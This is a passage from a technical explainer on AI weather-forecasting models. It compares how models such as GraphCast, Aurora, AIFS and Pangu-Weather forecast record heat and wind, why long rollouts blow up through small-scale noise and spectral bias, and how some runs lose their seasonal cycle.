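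A later comparison that Zhang worked on complicates this result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all the models with the same ECMWF analysis, using forecasts from 2022 for 1 to 10 days ahead. In the table, a false alarm is a predicted record that did not occur, and the "predicted" columns give the number of predicted records for each one observed.

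| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Heat: predicted | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms | Wind: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES correctly predicts more records, but about two thirds of its predicted heat records are false alarms. Aurora predicts far fewer, and most of those occur. All three learned models underpredict wind records more severely than heat records, as one would expect if smoothing removes small features first.

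The ranking depends on how a score weighs these errors. HRES generally did best on squared error calculated only over observed records. When the squared error covered everything beyond the record threshold, including false alarms, Aurora generally did best, and HRES did much worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. But this second score favors models that rarely predict extremes, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss equally far from the threshold. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from errors in their strength, the four models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's.

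### Comparing like with like

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object to comparing a conditional mean from a model such as GraphCast with a single physical run from HRES. Predicting the mean mutes extremes, so muted extremes don't show that the model lacks information about extreme weather.

ECMWF's HRES forecast and its physics-based ensemble come from the same physical model. In more than 80 percent of the record cases, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average, so its error on records was much smaller. By the standard of the earlier test, averaging the physics-based forecasts would make the model look worse at extremes.

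Wessel and colleagues therefore compared whole ensembles, testing WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's ensemble on heat records in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The last column of the table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

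| Ensemble | Members | Heat records above every member | Better Brier score at three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 50 | 39–45% | (reference) |
| ECMWF, corrected | 51 | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast, operational | 56 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | 9–17% | 24% |

For about four in ten heat records, no member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble was as hot as the real weather. WeatherNext 2 has a few more members, but far too few to explain the gap between them.

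The correction almost completely closed the gap in missed records. Much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was therefore that its members were too similar to one another and too often all too cool, a known fault that weather services can correct. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, so its Brier score improved less than the learned models' scores did.

The choice of reference data matters more for records than for ordinary weather. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The main results use the analysis, which also provided the starting states. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score at three days. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the learned models, but by a smaller margin. In the uncorrected forecasts, 50 to 52 percent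 of station records were hotter than any member of the learned ensembles predicted, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's ensemble.

The test covers one year, one version of ECMWF's ensemble, and temperature over land up to five days ahead, so it gives little information about hurricanes, strong winds or heavy rain. Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to ten days and to cold and wind records, also for 2022 but on a coarser 1.5-degree grid. They used a CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. With ERA5 as the reference, four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's at two days by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. At ten days the advantage shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For wind, three of the four did better than ECMWF's at the record threshold, while a reduced version of GenCast was 29 percent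 worse at two days.

A model can score better by avoiding false alarms, which is valuable, without better forecasting the records that happen. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's advantage over ECMWF's ensemble on heat at two days came from cases without a record, in which it gave a record less probability. In the cases where a record did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3 percent worse than the ensemble's.

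Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of single forecasts for 2020. For temperature, the ranking on observed records reversed when they changed the reference from ERA5 to ECMWF's analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference and at every lead time tested. The evidence that single learned forecasts underpredict extreme wind is therefore stronger than the evidence about heat. The wind result also fits the cyclone results, in which the loss changed storm strength.

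### Weather missing from the training data

Smoothing weakens events in a forecast even if the training data contain many similar ones. A "gray swan" is a different problem because it is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. Changing the loss may therefore not help.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from the effect of missing storms in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained two versions of FourCastNet with the same loss, one on all the data and the other on data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. Both predicted ordinary weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. The missing storms must explain the difference. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin still had some skill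 at predicting Category 5 storms there.

Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024 suggests that this kind of transfer can also work outside experiments. The rain was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the case attribute the successful forecasts to similar weather elsewhere in the training data, and call the effect "translocation". One case doesn't show how often this works, but it does show that weather can break a local record and still resemble events in a global model's training data.

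This also affects the large test of records. Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell, and a record temperature for London is routine in many other places. Their test therefore mixes events that have close counterparts elsewhere with events that have none. But an unfamiliar combination of wind, moisture and temperature may break no local record.

An earlier experiment tested models on a whole weather situation outside their training data. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) took the storm behind the 2017 Oroville Dam emergency in California and changed its conditions to resemble a future climate, with a physics-based model as the reference. After 24 hours, the effect of that change had almost entirely disappeared in FourCastNet's original network, and even more so in SFNO. Smoothing of unpredictable detail should still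 be modest so soon, so it is unlikely to explain the loss. These are early models, though, and later ones may extrapolate better.

Some models can generate events more extreme than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a test of StormGen, a model that generates rainfall maps. All 96 storm periods beyond a chosen limit of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, were withheld from training. Given the initial rainfall of these storms, StormGen still produced many storms beyond the limit. However, generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting when and where a real one will strike.

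Ensembles don't automatically solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that learned ensembles train on the same historical data as the models that make single forecasts. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned ensembles may also have trouble extrapolating. Their results don't rule this out, but in their main comparison the forecasts of record heat were no worse than ECMWF's.

### Reading a smooth map in a warning office

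A smoothed forecast is more reliable for a cyclone's position than for its strength. The central pressure and peak wind on the map are close to an average over possible storms, so they don't show the worst case. A wide, shallow low could be a weak storm predicted with confidence or the average of several deep storms in different places, so a smooth map doesn't mean the forecast is certain. An ensemble with realistic members can distinguish these two cases.

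A heat forecast just below the record still leaves a chance that the record will be broken. Suppose the record is three standard deviations above normal and the forecast is two above. If the forecast is an accurate conditional mean with a correlation of 0.8, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance of passing the record is then about 4.8 percent, or 1 in 21, compared with 1 in 740 on an ordinary day. The temperature on the map alone would not show this increase. Whether it justifies a warning depends on the harm from a false alarm and the harm from being unprepared.

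In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted single forecasts into probabilities based on what happened after past forecasts of similar values. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. A forecast that understates extremes can therefore still be good for warnings if its values rise and fall with the real danger. But they fitted the conversion to the same data they tested it on, so a weather service would probably gain less in practice.

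Predictions of extreme heat also remain useful 10 to 15 days ahead. When the models tested by Decancq and colleagues predicted extreme heat at that range, the temperature turned out above average in roughly 70 to 95 percent of cases. That could justify early preparations, such as checking hospital staffing, well before anyone can say how hot it will get. A smooth forecast that shows no extreme heat is much weaker evidence that none will occur, because most of these models missed the great majority of it.

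Corrections based on past forecasts can't be relied on for an event unlike anything in the record. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel. If a physics-based run shows a much stronger storm than a smoothed forecast does, the forecaster shouldn't give the two equal weight in judging the storm's strength, because the smoothed forecast would probably be weaker even if both models had the same information.

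## Why small-scale errors make some long runs blow up

GraphCast's forecasts are too smooth on day five, but its long rollouts end in noise. Speckle appears on the map, grows with each step, and within about a year pushes the values outside the range of any real atmosphere. Pangu-Weather's forecasts are almost as smooth, yet it ran for two years without blowing up. So the amount of blurring in the first week doesn't reliably predict whether a long run will blow up.

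### Eight models run for two years

Lehmann and colleagues started seven of their eight models from ten dates, three months apart, between January 2022 and April 2024. They could start FuXi from only five, because its input data ended earlier. All the models except DLESyM have grids of about 0.25 degrees. DLESyM is a small climate emulator (a model built for long runs) with a grid of about one degree. They ran Pangu-Weather with only its six-hour network and used version 1.1 of the single-forecast AIFS system.

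To detect blow-up, the researchers followed the highest and lowest value of each variable anywhere on the globe, smoothed over four days. A run blows up if either series meets two conditions:

- Over some 30-day window, its logarithm follows a straight line, steeper than a set minimum, with a coefficient of determination ($R^2$) above 0.9. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
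- It leaves the range that ERA5 covered from 1979 to 2020, widened by a fifth on each side, within 120 days, and stays outside for at least three days in a row.

The blow-up date is the first day of that window. It marks the start of the growth, so the map can still look ordinary for weeks afterwards. The straight-line condition is fairly weak, because a steady climb from 310 to 330 kelvin is also almost straight on a logarithmic scale. Identifying a blow-up therefore depends heavily on the range condition. FourCastNet failed too quickly for a 30-day window, so the researchers used six days for that model.

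The test for small-scale energy averages the strength of all waves shorter than 400 km. A run fails if this average stays above ERA5's 1990–2019 maximum for more than 30 days. If the average is already too high on the first day, the reported result is zero, because repeated steps can't have caused the excess. The test detects only excess energy, so a blurred forecast passes it.

The table gives the number of days to each failure, averaged over all start dates. "None" means no run failed within 730 days, and a dash means the model doesn't predict the variable. The 100 hPa level is about 16 km up.

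| Model | Blow-up: near-surface temperature | Blow-up: 500 hPa height | Blow-up: 100 hPa temperature | Excess energy: near-surface temperature | Excess energy: 500 hPa height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | none | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | – | none | 16 |
| SFNO | none | 706 | 546 | none | 106 |
| AIFS | 338 | 25 | 602 | 252 | 16 |
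| GraphCast | 305 | 253 | 233 | 17 | 14 |
| FuXi | 3 | 121 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| FourCastNet | 6 | 9 | – | 10 | 0 |

In the run that began in January 2024, FourCastNet blew up in all five of its tested variables after 10 to 12 days. GraphCast blew up in all nine of its tested variables after 315 to 453 days, or 10 to 15 months. Its average blow-up times over the ten start dates were shorter, at 8 to 11 months.

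Aurora, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM did not blow up from any start date. SFNO also completed the January 2024 run, but its 100 hPa temperature failed the test from some other start dates. For the 500 hPa height, SFNO averaged 706 days with a standard deviation of 76. One failure in ten runs would give those figures if the other nine runs count as 730 days.

The results hardly depend on the exact definition of a blow-up. When the required $R^2$ was varied between 0.80 and 0.95, the blow-up date for GraphCast's wind at 300 hPa stayed between day 321 and day 363. A few late failures are less certain. At the strictest setting, AIFS no longer counted as blowing up in temperature or humidity at 100 hPa.

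The energy measure is more sensitive, at least for the 500 hPa height. SFNO exceeded the limit on day 5 when only waves shorter than 250 km were counted, on day 142 with a 400 km cut-off, and never with a 500 km cut-off. Even Aurora exceeded it from the first day at wavelengths below 250 km. ERA5's height field is so smooth that a little extra detail exceeds its historical maximum.

### What an early failure means for an operational model

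ECMWF uses AIFS daily, yet the model's 500 hPa height began to blow up after 25 days on average. The test can detect a blow-up at a single point because it measures the global maximum across AIFS's 542,080 grid points. The decline in AIFS starts at isolated points. Lehmann and colleagues found that the height climbed rapidly at the poles while it stayed realistic elsewhere, including over North America.

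An early date therefore shows that a fault is growing somewhere, but the fault may affect only a small part of the map, and a forecast for Europe may still be useful. AIFS Single also normally stops at day 15, before most of these failures begin. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists no blow-up, and its first entry is the opposite problem, too little energy at scales below 1,000 km.

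The same list describes a local fault that did reach users. At certain grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, AIFS Single produced rain day after day under clear skies, usually 1 or 2 mm but sometimes 25 mm. ECMWF traced the fault to the weight given to soil moisture in training, which had led the network to link soil moisture to rainfall in an unphysical way. Cutting that weight by a factor of 100 removed the false rain but left overall skill about the same, so a fault that is obvious on a map can evidently go unnoticed in an average score.

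AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble design, failed even earlier. Lehmann and colleagues ran it five times from one start date with different random numbers. On average, sea-level pressure began to blow up on day 2, the 500 hPa height on day 6 and near-surface temperature on day 26. Only the wind at 300 hPa did not blow up during the two-year runs.

Day 2 is the start of the 30-day window, which doesn't mean the pressure map is wrong that day. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* better describes what a forecaster would see. Unphysical patterns can appear at long lead times, particularly after day 10, mainly beneath high ground. They are clearest in sea-level pressure and in the temperature at 1,000 hPa, a level that lies below the surface in the mountains. One example appeared beneath the Andes on day 15.

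Under a mountain, these quantities describe air that isn't there, so errors in them matter little to most users. But the network uses the same values as input for its next step, so the errors can spread.

Lang and colleagues found AIFS-CRPS stable in 46-day runs, but their setup may explain the apparent conflict with the benchmark. They ran a coarser one-degree version, with eight ensemble members from each of 260 start dates, and judged it by weekly averages on a 2.5-degree grid, which would largely hide a fault at a few points. The coarser version may also be more stable, but nobody has put both versions through the same test.

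Both AIFS results predate version 2, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026, so they can't settle how the current models behave.

### How fine noise spreads

Too much small-scale energy is a warning sign, but it does not necessarily mean a run will blow up. GraphCast's temperature at 500 hPa blew up on day 315, and its small-scale energy had been too high since day 75. Lehmann and colleagues split the spectrum into bands and saw the excess begin at wavelengths below 400 km, then move to intermediate ones. The excess appeared in the same order in AIFS. In SFNO and DLESyM, the 500 hPa height also gained too much small-scale energy, but the excess stayed at small scales and the runs continued.

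The energy test doesn't always give advance warning of a blow-up. Four of GraphCast's nine variables, the two winds and the two humidities, began to blow up before they failed it. Near-surface wind began to blow up on day 453 but didn't fail the test until day 636. These fields naturally contain a lot of fine detail, so the test's limit for them is high, and runaway growth in a small area barely changes a global average.

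Small differences in growth per step lead to very different dates. Suppose that noise starts at a thousandth of the strength of real weather and that every six-hour step multiplies it by $g$. It reaches full strength after

$$n = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}\ \text{steps}.$$

| Growth per step | Time to full strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 days |
| 1% | 174 days |
| 0.1% | 4.7 years |

Failure after 10 days, about when FourCastNet failed, corresponds to error growth of about 19 percent per step. For GraphCast's 500 hPa temperature, which failed after 315 days, the growth is only about 0.5 percent per step. With even slower growth, a model could complete two years and still blow up in the fifth year.

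Noise moves to larger scales because the steps are nonlinear. Wind carries temperature, for example, so the change in temperature depends on a product of the two. Multiplying two waves gives

$$\cos(ax)\cos(bx) = \tfrac12\cos\big((a-b)x\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big((a+b)x\big).$$

In the atmosphere, two short waves with wavenumbers 100 and 95 interact nonlinearly to produce one wave with wavenumber 195 and another with wavenumber 5, which is as long as the largest patterns in the jet stream. A neural network is nonlinear too, so errors in fine detail can become errors in the large-scale flow.

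Lang and colleagues identified one source of the noise while developing AIFS-CRPS. The network predicts a change, which the model adds to the previous state. To move a cold front 200 km east, the network must add the front at its new position and subtract it exactly from the old one. Any mismatch leaves a faint residue, which becomes part of the next input. In an early version, the residue built up at small scales and then spread to larger ones. By day 12, the contour lines on 500 hPa height maps were wiggly.

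They fixed this by blurring the previous state before adding the change:

$$X_{n+1} = U\big(D(X_n)\big) + f(X_n).$$

Here $D$ transfers the map to a grid with a spacing of about 310 km, and $U$ transfers it back. This removes small features from the old map at every step, so the network has to generate them again. A slight excess of fine-scale energy remained, but it no longer grew noticeably during the forecast.

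ECMWF later developed a loss meant to reduce the excess. The CRPS at single grid points doesn't measure how wide a feature is. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated this with sine waves in random positions. The ordinary CRPS was the same for every predicted wavelength, because the values at any one point had the same distribution. When they split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range separately, the score was best at the correct wavelength.

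They then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS that shared the first stage of training. After that, one continued with the ordinary score, while the other used the sum of two scores, one for a smoothed map and one for the fine detail that smoothing had removed. The two versions had almost identical forecast skill, but the second had less surplus fine-scale energy, especially in the 500 hPa height. Some surplus remained at the smallest scales.

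ECMWF adopted this loss in version 2 of AIFS ENS and stopped blurring the previous state. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report fewer artifacts. The upgrade also changed the connections inside the network and put limits on some variables, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

### Adding noise on purpose

If blow-up comes from noise that grows, a stable model should remove noise from its input. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by comparing a run from a clean starting state with a run from the same state plus random noise. They added the noise independently at every grid point and made it as large as the normal variation of each variable. Such noise contains waves of every length in equal amounts. At 45 degrees latitude, about nine tenths of it is in waves shorter than 400 km, so the test mainly shows how a model responds to fine-scale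 errors.

The difference between the two runs levelled off in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather, but soon grew exponentially in GraphCast. AIFS showed a mixture of both. This pattern matches the blow-up results well.

Chaos makes any two runs drift apart, so a lasting difference between them is not in itself a fault. Over the first ten days, the difference shrank while the model removed part of the noise, then grew as the two runs developed different weather.

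Even when the difference is steady, the maps can be unrealistic. Pangu-Weather removed the noise but settled into unphysical maps, while Aurora and SFNO returned to plausible weather that kept changing.

With noise ten times as strong, SFNO's difference from the clean run grew rapidly. Aurora's still levelled off, and so did Pangu-Weather's after a longer delay. AIFS's also levelled off, although the weaker noise had already badly disturbed its maps. Aurora was the most robust model overall. When the researchers replaced its starting weather with a picture of a cat, Aurora produced realistic weather again within about 50 steps, or 12 days.

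The added noise is much stronger than the errors a model makes in one step, and it has no structure. A model's own errors can be more organised, like the residue behind a moving front. The test shows whether a model can filter out random noise, which appears to be necessary for a stable run, but it can't show whether the model also removes the errors it creates.

### Do networks fail to learn small scales?

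Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) argue in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* that all blow-ups and unphysical long runs share a basic cause, spectral bias. This is the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns first during training, and fine ones poorly or not at all.

Their mathematical argument, which they take from earlier work, concerns a network with one hidden layer that fits a curve in one dimension. Training changes each weight $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For the part of the loss at wavenumber $k$, the size of the gradient is roughly

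$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial\theta}\right| \approx A(k)\; e^{-\pi k/(2|w|)}\; F,$$

where $A(k)$ is the size of the remaining error at that wavenumber, $w$ is a weight inside the network and $F$ is a factor of moderate size.

At first the errors are large, and the network quickly learns the long waves. After that, $A(k)$ is close to zero for long waves. It is also small for short waves, because they contain little energy. In the simplified atmosphere that the researchers studied, the shortest waves have about a millionth of the energy of the longest, and so about a thousandth of the amplitude.

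The exponential factor shrinks the gradient further. With $w = 10$, this factor is about 1,200 times smaller at wavenumber 50 than at wavenumber 5. The weights almost stop changing before the network has learned the short waves. Extending this result to deep networks requires further approximations.

According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the small-scale error spreads to the large scales over many steps. The run blows up if the error leaves the large-scale flow with too much energy, but if it leaves too little, the run stays bounded and drifts into an unphysical state.

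In the paper's long runs, FourCastNet, GraphCast and the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather blew up. SFNO and the 6-hour and 24-hour versions of Pangu-Weather stayed bounded, but their ten-year averages were wrong. Pangu-Weather, for example, had strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero. The good result for Pangu-Weather in the later benchmark therefore applies to its six-hour version, not to all four versions.

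#### A three-part remedy

The researchers propose a method called FouRKS, which has three parts:

- An extra term in the loss penalises errors in the strength of short waves.
- The network predicts a rate of change, and a standard numerical method (fourth-order Runge-Kutta) calls it four times per step to calculate the next state more accurately.
- Every two days during the run, the method readjusts the last two layers of the network until the short waves match their average strength in the training data. A second network helps to supply the fine detail.

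With all three parts, a small network simulated a simplified jet stream for 300,000 days with realistic averages and variability. On ERA5 data, it ran for ten years with a realistic average and spectrum of the 500 hPa height. That test used a two-degree grid and only three variables (the heights of three pressure levels), and it had no seasons. The spectrum after ten years is weak evidence because the method keeps forcing it towards the correct spectrum.

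Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the parts separately on the jet stream. The extra loss term corrected the spectrum of the first step down to the smallest scales, but the error grew faster than in the original network. The numerical method slowed the error for about 30 days. With both parts together, the run was still unphysical after about 60 days. Only the repeated correction kept it stable. These results suggest that missing fine detail in the first step is not the whole cause of the instability.

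#### Two facts that don't fit

GraphCast is an exception even in the original paper. Its spectral bias appeared to stay constant as the forecast went on, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that some other mechanism makes it unstable. The paper's general explanation of blow-up is therefore incomplete at best, because it leaves out one of the best-known cases.

Subich and colleagues restored most of GraphCast's fine detail with an adjusted loss and the same network. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, also compared the spectra of twelve one-degree versions of AIFS-CRPS with different losses, and every loss that explicitly took scale into account made the spectra more realistic. These results raise another problem, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe spectral bias as built into the network, so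 that more data, longer training or a larger network can't remove it.

These networks can evidently produce fine detail, and whether they do depends on the loss. A weaker form of the argument still holds. Small-scale errors count for little under an ordinary loss, so training does little to correct them, and a changed loss gives them more weight. Lang and colleagues think differences in the effective weight of each scale probably explain most of the differences between their spectra. For models trained on squared error, the double penalty also explains the missing detail, even if the network has no bias.

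Restoring detail doesn't necessarily make a long run more stable. AIFS-CRPS keeps its fine detail over 15 days while AIFS Single blurs, yet AIFS-CRPS blew up earlier in the benchmark. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added random noise to the training targets, a method that had stabilised other models, and found no improvement. Producing a realistic spectrum after one step and resisting error growth seem to be separate properties.

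### Retraining Aurora and SFNO

Published models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which choice makes a run stable. Lehmann and colleagues therefore trained small versions of two stable models from scratch, changing one choice at a time. The small Aurora had 113 million parameters instead of 1.3 billion, and the small SFNO had 97 million instead of 289 million. Both models normally predict the full next state. These baseline versions ran for four years without blowing up, except that the small SFNO's temperature at 100 hPa blew up in runs from some start dates.

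When the researchers trained the small Aurora to predict the change over six hours instead, its near-surface temperature blew up after 72 days. A simple calculation suggests why. Let $\delta_n$ be the speckle on the map after $n$ steps, and let every step add a small new error $e$. Then

$$\delta_{n+1} = \begin{cases} G\,\delta_n + e & \text{if the network predicts the full state,}\\ (1+R)\,\delta_n + e & \text{if it predicts the change.}\end{cases}$$

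$G$ and $R$ measure how strongly the network's output responds to speckle in its input. If the output doesn't respond, both are zero. The full-state model replaces the old speckle at every step, so its error stays at $e$. The model that predicts changes keeps the old speckle and adds $e$ at every step, so if $e$ is always the same, the total after two years is $2{,}920\,e$. If $R is even slightly positive, the error grows exponentially. A model that predicts changes has to detect speckle and subtract it to remove it.

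GraphCast and AIFS both predict changes, which may help explain why they blow up. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, because they did not retrain either model.

Whether a model predicts changes or full states doesn't by itself determine whether it stays stable. Predicting changes improved the small SFNO's short forecasts and its seasonal cycle. The researchers suggest this is because SFNO has a direct connection from its input to its output, which gives it access to the starting values either way. The basic network that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for comparison predicted full states and still reached unphysical values within 100 days.

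Most other choices had little effect on whether runs blew up. The small Aurora stayed stable with grids of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees, with steps of 6 and 24 hours, with 3 pressure levels instead of 13, and without maps of land, soil and elevation. It also stayed stable with another method of normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, although the researchers had expected this choice to matter. Removing the date from its input made the seasons disappear but didn't cause a blow-up.

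The finer 0.25-degree grid did make both versions that used it slowly build up more small-scale energy than ERA5 has. The version with 24-hour steps gained more than the one with six-hour steps, although it took a quarter as many steps. Neither blew up in four years. This result doesn't extend to very short steps, such as those of Pangu-Weather's one-hour network.

The experiments also cast doubt on a common explanation in earlier studies, that SFNO is stable because its coarser internal grid cuts off the shortest waves. When Lehmann and colleagues doubled the resolution of that grid, the model still didn't blow up.

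They also ran versions of both models saved at different stages of training, and none blew up. They conclude that resistance to blow-up may be a property of the architecture. But Alet and colleagues found an unstable network while developing FGN, and retraining the same design from a different random starting point fixed the instability. This counterexample and the small Aurora's failure at 72 days suggest that a good architecture helps but that training can still produce an unstable model.

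### The role of the poles

Blow-up often becomes visible first near the poles, so Lehmann and colleagues chose the Arctic to illustrate their runs. On a latitude-longitude grid, the points crowd together towards the poles. With a spacing of 0.25 degrees, they are only 120 metres apart in the last row before the pole. If a network treats the map as a flat image, polar weather appears stretched in that image.

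Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this distortion as a separate possible cause, because it can make energy pile up near the poles. Designs that account for the Earth's shape, such as SFNO, should avoid much of it, though SFNO still produced unphysical averages near the poles in the team's ten-year run. In the team's experiments, an ordinary network also became unstable when simulating a simplified jet stream that has no poles.

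AIFS uses a grid with fewer points in the rows near the poles, which keeps the spacing nearly uniform, as *AIFS* (2024) explains. Its 500 hPa height still fails at the poles first, so crowded grid points can't be the reason. Aurora and Pangu-Weather use the ordinary latitude-longitude grid, whose points crowd together near the poles, yet neither blew up from any of the ten start dates.

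## How a run can stay bounded and still collapse

Pangu-Weather and Aurora both completed two-year runs, and their values stayed bounded. At the end, Aurora still had summers, winters and passing storms near the ground, but Pangu-Weather no longer had seasons.

People often say that a run like this has "collapsed to climatology", but they also use that phrase for two other outcomes, one of which is what a well-trained forecast should do.

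### Three outcomes with one name

A forecast can fade to climatology, the smooth average map for the date. At long lead times, climatology gives the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained on that loss should approach it. The forecast still shows the seasons because climatology includes them.

A run can also get stuck in a state that hardly changes from month to month. That state may not match the average for any season or for the whole year.

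Finally, a run can keep producing realistic weather for the time of year even after its storms no longer depend on the weather it started from. Such a run is no longer a forecast, but it has not collapsed, because its weather still changes from day to day.

Take a town where the average temperature rises from 0 °C in mid-January to 20 °C in mid-July, and single days scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The three outcomes would look like this:

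| Outcome | Single map | Temperature in the town | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded forecast | Smooth, typical of the date | Smooth seasonal curve | 4.0 °C all year |
| Run frozen at 10 °C | Smooth, or like ordinary weather | Flat line | 4.0 °C in April and October, 10.8 °C in January and July |
| Realistic weather unrelated to the start | Ordinary weather for the season | Seasonal curve with daily ups and downs | 5.7 °C all year |

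The 5.7 °C error is the long-range limit for realistic forecasts described earlier, and it is 41 percent above climatology's error. ECMWF calls this limit the error saturation level, and according to its guide for forecast users, smoothed forecasts level off below it. A low error months ahead therefore doesn't show that a run is healthy.

The frozen run's error rises and falls with the real seasons, so someone who checked it only in April would find it as accurate as climatology.

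### Measuring the loss of seasons

To detect lost seasons, Lehmann and colleagues compare how far the run and the real weather each depart from climatology. With $\hat u$ for the run, $u$ for ERA5, $c$ for climatology and a bar for the average over the map, their variance ratio is

$$V = \frac{\overline{(\hat u-c)^2}}{\overline{(u-c)^2}}.$$

This is the squared strength $s^2$ from the earlier calculation of the best damping. If the run and the real weather are unrelated, the run's mean squared error is $1+V$ times climatology's. A fully faded forecast has $V=0$, and realistic weather has a $V$ of about 1. For the town frozen at 10 °C, $V$ is close to zero in April but reaches $10^2/4^2 = 6.25$ in January and July.

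To decide how large a ratio to accept, the researchers took two-year stretches of ERA5 starting on 1 January of each year from 2000 to 2019. They made two copies of each, one shifted 30 days earlier and one 30 days later, so that real weather appeared in the wrong month. For each variable, the highest ratio in these 40 series became the limit. The limit is 5.5 for near-surface temperature, 6.3 for humidity at 100 hPa, and between 1.7 and 2.8 for the others. A run loses its seasonality on the first day that its ratio exceeds the limit and stays above it for at least 15 days.

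The table gives the number of days until that happens, averaged over the same start dates as in the blow-up tests. "None" means no run lost its seasonality within 730 days, and a dash means the model doesn't predict the variable.

| Model | Near-surface temperature | 500 hPa height | Near-surface wind | 100 hPa temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none | 405 |
| SFNO | none | none | none | 699 |
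| DLESyM | none | none | – | – |
| AIFS | 520 | 605 | none | 473 |
| GraphCast | 152 | 175 | 619 | 156 |
| Pangu-Weather | 147 | 185 | none | 201 |
| FuXi | 101 | 142 | 184 | 69 |
| FourCastNet | 12 | 15 | 14 | – |

In the run that began in January 2024, Pangu-Weather's near-surface temperature stopped following the seasons after 126 days, or about four months. The average over ten start dates was closer to five months. The temperature may actually stop following the seasons earlier, because the ratio can't exceed the limit until the real season has moved away from the one the model is stuck in.

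Pangu-Weather's near-surface wind passed the test for two years, but this is weak evidence that the run was stable. Wind varies less with the seasons than temperature does, so a forecast stuck on one map of ordinary winds would still depart from climatology about as much as real winds do, keeping $V$ near 1.

The measure also responds to runaway growth once it affects enough of the map, which is probably why FourCastNet fails within two weeks. It barely responds to local growth. The 500 hPa height in AIFS kept its seasonal cycle for 605 days, although it had begun to blow up at the poles long before then. Because the measure detects only departures that are too large, a forecast that faded perfectly to climatology would pass indefinitely.

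### The state Pangu-Weather settled into

*Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year Pangu-Weather run that began in November 2021. The air about 1.5 km up was 5.4 °C colder than in ERA5 in the first year and 8.4 °C colder in the second. By the second year, the seasonal swing in near-surface Arctic temperature had shrunk to 5.7 °C, compared with 28.4 °C in ERA5. These temperatures do not match the average for each date, as they would have if the run had simply faded.

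Lehmann and colleagues describe the end point as a global state that doesn't change with time. The run by Wang and colleagues still had a fifth of the Arctic's seasonal swing, so calling it "frozen" is a slight exaggeration. The state was much too cold to be a real average, so calling it a collapse to climatology is misleading.

### What the date does

Unlike most learned weather models, Pangu-Weather doesn't receive the date as an input, and Lehmann and colleagues think this is the likely reason it loses the seasonal cycle.

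A network that isn't given the date has to infer the season from the weather. In the example town, mid-April and mid-October both average 10 °C. The seasonal average rises by about 0.04 °C per six-hour step in April and falls by the same amount in October. If nothing else in the input distinguishes the two months, the best forecast under squared error is the average of the two trends, which is zero.

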